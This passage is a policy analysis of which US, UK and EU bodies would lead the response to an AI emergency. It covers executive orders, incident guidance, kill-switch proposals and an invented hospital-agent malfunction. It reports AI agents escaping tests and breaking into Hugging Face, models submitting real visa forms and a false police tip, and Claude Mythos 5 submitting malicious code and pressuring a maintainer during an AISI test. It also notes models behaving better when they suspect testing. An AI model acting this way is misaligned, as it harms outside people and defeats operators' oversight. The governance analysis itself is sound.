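In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a public release would be too dangerous, according to Gold's CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Most of the order therefore concerns hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that finds and checks software flaws and organises the patches. It also directs several agencies to design a classified test of models' hacking skills, which the director of the NSA uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other partners. They can decline, since the order rules out compulsory licensing.

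The table groups the main duties by type. Its information on the memorandum comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices.

| Body | Duty | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Run the clearinghouse for software flaws | Information sharing |
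| NSA | Decide which models count as covered | Testing |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Design the hacking test and the scheme for early access | Testing |
| Commerce, through its standards agency, NIST | Advise on the test and the scheme | Testing |
| National Cyber Director | Advise on most of the order's main tasks | Coordination |
| CISA | Tell civilian agencies to strengthen their defences, and help states, hospitals and utilities get security tools | Prevention |
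| Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Law enforcement |
| NSA (memorandum) | Help willing companies protect their models and data centres | Testing and information sharing |
| Director of National Intelligence (memorandum) | Lead the collection of intelligence on foreign AI | Information sharing |

None of these duties is emergency response. Prosecution comes closest, but it requires someone to charge. The order does not mention FEMA or the health department, and it mentions hospitals only as places that should have better security tools.

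An order about cyber defence is not an obvious place for an emergency plan, and this one leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. It adds work without adding money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The agencies' roles are also unsettled. Horizon notes that the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months before the order, and expects a different set of agencies to lead if the next alarming advance comes in biology.

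### Attacks on AI and harm caused by AI

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the job of preparing for AI incidents. At a workshop on May 14, 2026, two NIST staff members proposed dividing these incidents into two categories (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). In "AI cybersecurity incidents", an adversary compromises an AI system, for example by stealing a copy of a model or poisoning the data it learns from. In "AI-induced incidents", the use or failure of an AI system does harm without anyone having compromised the system.

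The first category fits the existing cyber plan, PPD-41, and the voluntary playbook that CISA published in 2025. The FBI looks for the attacker and CISA helps the victim.

The second is too broad for one owner. It includes criminals and foreign states that use AI to break into computers, and the FBI and CISA already deal with them. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that CISA issued an alert on November 30, 2026, about tools that let AI agents carry out intrusions, and that the FBI publicised its own advice a day later. CISA judged that the tools let attackers work faster and hit more targets but do not change their methods. If a model helped somebody make a poison, the result would be a crime and a medical emergency, both of which have a lead agency.

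No federal body owns AI malfunctions. If a faulty AI system blacks out a city, the Energy Department can lead on restoring power, but no agency leads on the fault itself. This gap matters because the same model may also be running in banks and hospitals, whose regulators would not normally share information with grid operators.

NIST plans to write recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunction, separately from its update of cybersecurity practice. It sets standards and does not run emergencies, so its recommendations would not settle which agency should lead. That decision belongs to the White House or Congress. NIST's report on the workshop, which drew more than 400 people, came out in November. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the report, still lists "clarifying coordination and responsibilities" among developers, deployers and users as future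 work.

### The October guidance on rogue agents

The Hugging Face break-in was one of many such incidents. Google also disclosed that a model had escaped from a test, and researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have happened over the summer, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

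On October 16 NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for advanced AI. The document's main contribution is the idea of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break limits its operator has set. Events in which an attacker tricked the agent into acting do not count. A control incident need not involve hacking or harm anyone outside the company, and could be an unauthorised payment or a machine that an agent moved without permission. The definition is much wider than that of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53, and would probably have covered what OpenAI's staff saw in May.

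The companies are responsible for all ten practices. One is to notify the government, and the guidance opens channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Having three recipients makes a warning less likely to get lost, which is Landau's argument for redundancy. It also makes it easier for each agency to assume that another is following up, because the practices do not put any of them in charge of what happens next.

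### Three episodes from 2026

In June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, against Anthropic. Officials worried that users could get around the safeguards on Mythos and on Fable, the public version of Mythos. Horizon describes the measure as a restriction on foreign access, but Gold says it forced Anthropic to pull both models. OpenAI agreed to nothing as drastic in the same period, but the White House wanted it to limit its strongest model to government-approved partners. Both companies objected, and Anthropic called the government's actions overblown. The disputes ended with the models on general release.

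The Commerce Department took charge quickly, but the June order had given it only an advisory role, and it was using a power meant for other purposes. Steven Chu's scientists gained their veto at BP's well in 2010 in much the same unplanned way. Such improvisation can work when officials know which company to call and can act before any damage is done. But it leaves the next company unable to tell which department might stop it, or by what standard.

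**CAISI's deleted announcement.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the unit within NIST that tests frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. On May 5 it announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give it early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. A few days later CAISI deleted the announcement at the request of the White House, which said the announcement would conflict with the coming order. According to Gold, the White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings between agencies.

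This looks more like rivalry than neglect. Some officials wanted the NSA to do the testing. Others replied that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would get in the way. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to keep the evaluations. Much of the industry also sees CAISI as its natural point of contact, though CAISI has only about 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year. In an emergency, the government might therefore leave out the people who know the models best.

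CAISI has since regained some standing. It helped write the October guidance under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). This could give CAISI more influence over decisions, but it raises doubts about whether its test results would stay independent.

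In a joint statement dated December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies, which had told the government first, described no immediate threat and withheld the methods. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies restricted access to the findings but announced no pause in their statement. On December 2, the NSA had urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

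This is the best evidence against the claim that nobody takes charge when AI causes alarm. The government heard early, and the NSA acted within days, partly because protecting codes has been its job for decades and this new kind of discovery fell within that remit. The companies also knew what they had found and chose to report it, whereas OpenAI in July did not know that its agents were the intruders. But the NSA could only ask, and its request would have given it no means of stopping the research if a company had refused.

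### A task force without CISA

On October 4 Trump announced a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

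The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that at its first meeting the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the President's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. It also assigned Michael to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

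Two incidents had already shown the need for such a system. Between May and August, an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a visa form submitted 20 incomplete applications to the real State Department website. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic did not detect it until late September. Hoefer recounts both incidents, which did little damage. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but without new rules it is unclear what penalty would follow.

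CISA has been largely missing from the project. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who think the group could stumble without CISA when it tries to work with the companies that run power, water and other vital services. CISA did help write the October guidance that appeared the day after the task force's first meeting. But the task force is setting up the reporting system, and CISA's place in that system is uncertain.

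CISA has also lost about a third of its workforce under Trump and scaled back its help to operators of critical infrastructure, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). Trump's nominee to lead it, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, faces opposition from senators of both parties. The agency has begun to rebuild, with about 400 candidates going through hiring or security checks and at least 600 more hires planned, according to *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era* (Sabin, 2026). It has also started a year-long review of its services, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But new staff take time to learn the work, so CISA would be short of experienced people if an emergency happened in the next few months.

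Sean Cairncross left as National Cyber Director in November and Clayton is filling in, so one person now runs the intelligence director's office, the AI task force and the White House cyber office. The country is closer to having a single owner for an AI emergency than it was in July, though this happened because of a vacancy. A senior official told Sabin that Clayton will hold the cyber post only until the Senate confirms a successor.

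### The case for shared oversight

Administration officials told CNN that dividing the work among several departments is right for a technology that touches so many industries. Some in Washington add that a fixed set of rules could soon be out of date. The White House similarly describes its cyber defences as a "whole-of-government approach".

The first argument is strong because a hospital regulator understands patients, a bank regulator understands bank runs, and no new AI agency could learn both fields quickly. Heather Hallett made a similar argument about pandemics in Britain, saying that a health department cannot run an emergency that spreads into every part of national life. Shared oversight also protects against one agency's mistakes or its closeness to the industry. The CAISI dispute suggests another benefit is that companies that distrust an intelligence agency can still work with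 a civilian one.

But these are mostly reasons to share the work of watching and regulating AI before anything goes wrong. Once an emergency has begun, several departments can contribute their expertise under one lead, as the fire service, the FBI and FEMA did at the Pentagon in 2001. The argument from flexibility is also a weaker objection to naming a lead than it may seem, because the President can name one by directive and change the choice when the technology changes, without new regulation of AI companies.

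### An invented case: an agent in sixty hospitals

Suppose a software supplier sells hospitals an AI agent that manages beds, pharmacy orders and laboratory requests. The agent runs on another company's frontier model, and sixty hospitals in five states use it. One night the model's developer installs an update. The agent, which has a target for clearing its queue, begins cancelling orders it wrongly treats as duplicates. It has proper access to the records, and nobody has attacked it.

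| Time | What happens | Who acts | Job without an owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–6 | One hospital finds orders missing and goes back to paper | The hospital and its supplier | Telling a federal agency |
| Hours 6–12 | Hospitals in other states find the same fault | Each hospital separately | Comparing the reports |
| Hours 12–24 | Hospitals suspect ransomware and turn ambulances away | The FBI looks for an intruder, CISA helps to restore records and the health department advises | None |
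| Hours 24–48 | The FBI finds no intruder | The developer, if it accepts that its model is at fault | Getting the agent switched off everywhere |
| Days 3–4 | Hospitals send patients across state lines | The health department, and FEMA if the President declares an emergency | None on paper |
| Day 5 | The developer offers a corrected version | Each hospital decides for itself | Checking that the agent is safe to restart |

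On the first day, it helps that the hospitals mistake the software fault for ransomware, because that brings in the FBI and CISA. PPD-41 allows the two agencies to form a coordination group with the federal health department, which handles the government's dealings with hospitals. A hospital that correctly suspected a software fault might have called only its supplier. CISA has not finished its mandatory reporting rule, so no general federal rule would require a hospital to call the agency.

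Responsibility becomes unclear when investigators find that there was no intruder. The FBI's role then ends, and CISA can restore records but cannot order a company to withdraw a product. The Food and Drug Administration can recall medical devices, but the law generally excludes software that handles hospital administration, so officials might first have to argue over whether the agent counts as a device. Commerce's export controls apply to access from abroad and would not shut down a model in Ohio. CAISI could help the developer find the fault, but it has no obligation to do so and no right of access to the hospitals.

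The supplier may well solve the problem without any of them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals, and the company withdrew the update within an hour and a half. Fear of lawsuits and lost customers gives a supplier a strong motive to act. In the invented case, though, the supplier might blame the model while the developer blames the supplier's software, and lawyers would advise both not to admit anything. Even without such a dispute, OpenAI was slow to recognise that the agents at Hugging Face were its own.

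### Proposals, tested on the hospitals

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants the government to declare AI a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the existing 16, and to make CISA the sector's lead agency for cyberthreats. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, argues in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) that CISA already looks after eight sectors and is used to problems that cross industries. In the hospital case, the designation would help most between hours 6 and 12. The developer would already know whom to call, and CISA would be well placed to notice that five states had the same fault.

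It would help less on the second day, because the proposal treats AI mainly as something valuable that attackers might disrupt, while the hospitals need protection from the AI. Leading a sector also would not let CISA order the agent off, so CISA could become an owner without authority. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicts that any attempt to name a federal lead for AI security would start a turf war, and the CAISI episode makes that easy to believe.

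Making CAISI the government's main contact for AI companies would bring in people who have tested these models and know the developers, which CISA lacks. They could try to reproduce the fault and advise on day 5 whether to restart the agent. But thirty people could not also answer calls from sixty hospitals, and CAISI would still depend on the developer's cooperation. It is better suited to being a lead agency's technical adviser than to leading the response itself.

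Michael's reporting system could alert Washington within hours if the supplier or the developer used it. Someone would then have to pass the report from a defense undersecretary to the health department, and so far no published plan explains how. Reports of near-misses may be more useful. GovAI, a research group whose work Hoefer cites, recommends reporting those too, and a report of an earlier test in which the agent had cancelled a few orders would have given the hospitals the warning they needed. According to Hoefer, the main obstacle is that a candid report about what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety official. With injured patients in five states, the developer's lawyers would recognize that risk immediately.

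Congress has several bills on related problems. One would create a federal body to investigate hacks driven by AI. That body could find the cause and keep the next supplier from repeating the mistake, but it would start work only after the damage, and the hospital agent did not hack anything. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain AI models before their release, and the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and security testing of frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service. Testing might catch the fault, which would be better than any response. But the fault appears only when an updated model is combined with one supplier's target and one kind of hospital record, so a test of the model alone could easily miss it. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027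 will have to be reintroduced.

Nobody has proposed the task force as an emergency lead, but it might do best of all on the second day. Clayton can call the head of an AI company with the President's authority, and the June dispute with Anthropic suggests that a developer under that kind of pressure would withdraw its model. The task force would be weaker at the start, because a pharmacist in Ohio who finds orders missing would not think of calling the Director of National Intelligence, and his office has no staff in hospitals.

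A directive could cover the remaining gaps by combining these roles. The health department would lead from the first report, because the patients are in hospitals. CISA would compare reports from different states, CAISI would advise on the fault, and one named official in the White House would deal with the developer. In a blackout caused by the same model, the Energy Department would lead instead, and the other three roles would stay the same. Most of this needs no new law, but the power to make an unwilling developer withdraw a model inside the United States probably does, and the June order does not provide it.

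## Who would own an AI emergency in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Since July 2026, AI policy in Britain has belonged to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's response to national emergencies. Britain therefore has a more obvious owner for an AI emergency than the United States does, but its ministers have no specific power to make an AI company switch off a model. European Union officials can order a powerful model off the market, but ownership of an emergency there is less clear because reports of an incident would go to several kinds of authority in as many as 27 countries.

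### Two questions in Parliament

In February 2026, UK ministers received two written questions about "loss of control", in which an AI system acts outside human control. One asked whether it would appear in the next National Risk Register, the public list of emergencies the government prepares for. Dan Jarvis answered for the Cabinet Office that the 2025 register already mentioned AI as a "chronic risk", and that loss-of-control scenarios were in a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

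The national register mostly covers sudden events, such as floods and power failures, and officials write a scenario for each so that somebody can plan the response. A chronic risk, by contrast, builds over years. A loss of control could happen overnight, yet the scenarios Jarvis mentioned were in one department's register.

The other question asked what mechanisms coordinated preparation across government for a loss of control. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for DSIT by describing research. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing frontier AI models, was studying whether models could evade human control, and a fund was distributing up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. He named no committee, plan or lead department, although the question had asked about such mechanisms. Parliamentary answers are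 short, so the omission doesn't prove that none existed.

### The department that disappeared

Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, abolished DSIT in July 2026, three years after Rishi Sunak created it. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, sets out most of the new arrangement.

| Job | Before July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, and responsibility for AISI | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
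| Cyber security of government and public services | DSIT | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Technical help for victims of cyberattacks | National Cyber Security Centre | No change |
| Coordinating a national crisis | Cabinet Office | No change |

Cabinet Office ministers now answer for AISI. Kanishka Narayan, now the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, attends Cabinet but divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the business department. A new AI Taskforce reports to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. Its chair, Lord (Patrick) Vallance, was the government's chief scientific adviser during COVID-19. On November 30 Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI's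 website still described the institute as part of DSIT on the day it published its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

It is less clear who would lead the response to an emergency. On October 12, Narayan told Parliament that the government was "developing our plans" for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) lists the National Cyber Security Centre, the culture department and AISI as partners in this work but does not say which would take charge. The Cabinet Office warns in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

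Until that plan exists, the general rules apply. The health department would lead if an AI failure mainly harmed patients, and the National Cyber Security Centre would coordinate the response to an attack on computer systems. If no department clearly fitted, the Cabinet Office would coordinate while the Prime Minister chose one. Britain therefore has a default owner for a malfunctioning agent that no department recognises as its own, but somebody has to tell the Cabinet Office about it first.

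### Is the centre a better home?

The best argument for the move is that the health department could not give orders to the Home Office or the Treasury during the pandemic. DSIT would have had the same problem if it had asked the energy department to take an AI system off the grid. The centre can also reach the companies quickly. In the days before the November announcement, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the risks they were seeing.

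The move also split up people who had only recently been brought together. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, an article for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop argues that DSIT had just got through the disruption of being set up, and that Burnham should have given it more backing instead of closing it. Dunlop points out that the AI minister now works across two departments, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service, the team that builds the state's own technology. Two weeks after the announcement, a committee of MPs complained that nobody had said which ministers would do what, or where DSIT's civil servants would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*.

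AISI was also hard to reach that summer. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting with MPs. Byrne did not blame the reorganisation, and AISI may have been busy.

Reorganising departments can also leave responsibilities unrelated to AI without a clear owner. In December 2025, Starmer, then Prime Minister, moved overall responsibility for severe space weather, including the response to it, from the energy department to DSIT (Starmer, 2025). Burnham abolished DSIT seven months later, and the fact sheet on the changes does not mention space weather. Government cyber security has moved twice in fourteen months, the first time in June 2025, when Starmer took it out of the Cabinet Office (Starmer, 2025, *Machinery of Government*). Grace Carter of the software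 company Elastic told SC Media UK that AI and cyber policy might be hard to coordinate from different parts of government, when AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre depend on working together.

The arrangement has another weakness that critics have discussed less. The Cabinet Office now coordinates national crises, promotes the use of AI across the civil service, and is responsible for the institute that tests AI models. If one of the government's own AI agents went wrong, the Cabinet Office might have to decide how serious the failure was after encouraging the agent's use. The health department was in a similar position early in the pandemic, when it both ran the response and reported on it.

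The centre is probably the better place to lead a response, but planning will probably suffer there for at least a year or so, because staff who are changing departments, managers and computer systems have less time to write an emergency plan. AI models will keep advancing in the meantime.

On September 4, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face break-in. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), it asked what the government had learned from the incident, who had to report such incidents, and whether voluntary promises from AI companies were still enough. It set a deadline of September 18. In an October statement that addressed some of these questions, Narayan wrote that the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess the risks and was considering how to identify and report near misses. That implies that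 the existing reporting rules were inadequate, though he did not say so outright.

### The watchdog's own incident

One of AISI's own cyber security tests also led to an incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published by AISI, concludes that nobody came to harm. AISI had allowed the model internet access and left its cyber safeguards off. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards for its own test that month, but had meant to keep its agents off the internet.

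AISI then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when AISI asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which may partly explain why they behaved better. Anthropic's own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

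AISI deserves some credit for publishing an embarrassing result and for testing explanations unfavourable to the model or the test. But the two accounts come from the organisation that ran the test and the one that built the model, so both have a stake in the findings. AISI is also helping to write the national plan for incidents involving AI agents. If one of its tests caused a serious incident, the government's best technical advisers would also be witnesses, and possibly the people at fault. Britain deals with this problem in air and rail accidents by using investigators who are independent of the operators and regulators. The AI plan could likewise name somebody outside AISI to take over when AISI is involved.

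### Powers to switch a model off

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the government also lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary, sets out the think tank's proposals for an AI bill. In an emergency, ministers could demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. Companies would have to report serious incidents and would take part in regular exercises with the government. The think tank borrowed the framework from Britain's plans for biological threats.

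Ministers do have some emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations on almost any subject when existing law is not enough. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30. The government did not use this power even for COVID-19, and using it against an AI company would mean writing the rules in the middle of the crisis. The think tank in effect proposes writing them beforehand, which worked well for oil spills.

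Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* by ControlAI, a campaign group that helped Sobel propose it. Peers called for a similar "kill switch" in September, and critics replied that it would solve only half the problem while British firms depended on foreign technology (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

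The critics are right that a minister who shuts down a data centre in Slough also cuts off all its other customers, which might include a hospital or a bank. If the model is running in Virginia, the shutdown won't stop it. A power to make British users disconnect from a model would be more precise and would work wherever the model ran.

In August 2026 the government proposed a related power, which would let a senior minister order companies in energy, water, transport, health and digital services to stop using, disable or remove a supplier's products on grounds of national security. It adapts the power that ministers used to restrict Huawei's equipment in Britain's 5G networks, according to Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. A minister could have used it to stop the hypothetical agent in the last section, which kept cancelling orders in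 sixty hospitals, only if an accidental fault counted as a threat to national security.

Ministers could also act in secret, without naming the supplier in public or sending it a copy of the order. Secrecy makes some sense against a hostile supplier, but not when a product has malfunctioned, because the supplier can't repair a fault that nobody has told it about.

In October the government proposed another amendment, on understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and how to prevent them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Compulsory inspection might also make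 some American companies less cooperative, since AISI sees their models before release because they choose to allow it. But if the government relies on voluntary access, it will find out during an emergency how far the companies are willing to cooperate.

By the end of November the bill had not become law. It would bring data centres and managed IT suppliers under the cyber rules. It would not cover government departments, although Burnham promised an amendment committing ministers to review that exclusion. He made the promise days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he thought AI tools had probably made possible.

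### The hospital agent in Europe

Suppose the same sixty hospitals were in five EU countries instead of five American states. The agent's supplier, the developer of the underlying model and the hospitals would all have duties, but under different laws.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, the cyber security directive | Hospital, to the national cyber response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | National cyber authority, by binding instructions to the hospital |
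| GDPR, the data protection law | Hospital, to the data protection authority | 72 hours after learning of a breach | That authority, by banning the use of personal data |
| AI Act, rules for "high-risk" systems | Supplier, to the market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted | That authority, by withdrawal or recall |
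| AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Developer, to the AI Office in the European Commission | "Without undue delay" | European Commission |
| DORA, for financial firms that use the same model | Bank, to its financial supervisor | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and 24 at most after noticing it | Supervisor, by making banks suspend a critical supplier's service |

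NIS2, in the first row of the table, would help most on the first night. It defines an incident by the damage to data, systems or services and does not require an attacker, so a hospital that has lost its pharmacy orders must report the loss whether or not it suspects AI. When an incident affects more than one member state, the national authorities must tell the others. In the American version of the case, nobody had the job of comparing reports from different states.

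This depends on national governments having put the directive into their own law. They had until October 2024, but in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not finished.

The AI Act gives the hospitals limited help. Its duty to report serious incidents applies to suppliers of high-risk systems, such as AI used for hiring, critical infrastructure or emergency triage. An agent that manages beds and pharmacy orders might not qualify unless it counted as a medical device. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, suppliers have little that they must report under this part of the law.

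Developers of the most powerful models must already track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. But a developer must first recognise that its model contributed to the incident, and a dispute with the supplier over whose product was at fault could delay the report.

### Who could order a halt in the EU

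The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the Commission has been able to order the withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model from the EU market since August 2. The United States has no equivalent law. But the Commission would normally evaluate the model and talk to the company first, which takes longer than a hospital can wait. Withdrawal would also cut off every other business in Europe that relies on the model, so officials would hesitate to order it because of one supplier's faulty agent.

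National authorities are the ones that could act on the agent itself, because the AI Office supervises a finished AI system mainly when one company made both the system and the model, and here two companies did. Each of the five countries' market surveillance authorities could order the agent off its own market and notify the rest, which would then have up to three months to object before the measure applied across the Union. Member states were supposed to name these authorities by August 2, 2025, but many missed the deadline, so a hospital in one of them might have found nobody to call about the AI itself.

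The quickest halt to an AI service so far came from a data protection authority. At the end of March 2023, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. The regulator was responding to privacy concerns rather than an emergency, but the episode shows that an existing authority can stop an AI service quickly when the law gives it a simple power. The order covered only people in Italy, so ChatGPT kept working in France.

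When several authorities have the power to stop a dangerous system, another may act if one fails to, as Landau would have expected. But they may disagree about what to do. A cyber authority might want the agent kept running in isolation so that engineers can study it, while a data protection authority wants it shut down. EU law requires these bodies to cooperate but does not put any of them in charge of the whole incident.

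In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under the cyber, data protection and financial rules, which would spare a hospital from filling in several forms. The reports would still go to different authorities, which would have to decide which of them was dealing with the problem.

### The EU's cyber crisis plan

The EU has a plan for computer emergencies that are too big for one country. Member states adopted the current version, usually called the Cyber Blueprint, in June 2025. National cyber response teams share technical findings through a network. Above them, national crisis managers meet in EU-CyCLONe, which assesses the impact and prepares options for ministers. Ministers in the Council of the EU make the political decisions, following the same crisis procedure as for other disasters.

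The plan covers large-scale cyber incidents, which are those that overwhelm one country or have a significant impact on at least two. The definition includes accidents, so the hospital agent could qualify. An AI failure that leaves computers running normally is less certain to qualify. If a model gave thousands of patients bad medical advice, no network would be down and no data would be missing, so health authorities would be more likely to handle the incident.

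Where the plan does apply, it would bring together the right people to restore hospital records and warn other countries, but few of them would know why a model had started to treat valid orders as duplicates. The blueprint is also a recommendation and leaves each government in charge on its own territory. EU-CyCLONe could help five governments agree to switch the agent off, but could not order them to. Like the American coordination group for cyberattacks, it relies on agreement among its members, which may take time.

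### Incidents that cross borders

American companies make many of the strongest AI models. If one of those models failed in London and Lyon on the same night, British and French officials would both need the developer's engineers, as would everyone else affected.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, starts from the view that rivalry between the United States and China makes a binding global agreement on AI close to impossible for now. It suggests that a crisis might change that and says governments should prepare. The paper compares three earlier crises. Cooperation improved after the financial crisis of 2008 because the harm was widely shared, people agreed on the cause, and institutions with some authority already existed. COVID-19 was at least as urgent, but governments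 argued over its origin and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. An AI incident could easily go the same way. For several days in July, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, and two governments in that position might have blamed each other.

The paper's most practical proposal is for rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries, hosted by the network of national AI safety and security institutes. Countries already lend each other such specialists for disease outbreaks and cyberattacks. The institutes know one another and have worked with the developers, so a team could start without a treaty. But the institutes would need a formal role in crises and much more stability than they have had. Within two months of the paper's publication in March 2026, the White House had told the American institute to stop communicating with the public,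 and by the end of July the British institute had moved to a different department.

The paper also recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically when a stated condition is met, with courts and parliaments able to check their use. An automatic trigger would avoid the hesitation that delayed the response to Katrina, provided officials can tell without argument whether the condition has been met. "An AI agent is operating on computers that its operator has no permission to use" would be a better trigger than "a serious loss of control", because engineers can establish it in hours. It is also close to the definition of a control incident that American agencies published in October.

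International declarations have so far been less demanding. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadline for doing so, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so Google would decide whether to send an alert about a fault in one of its models.

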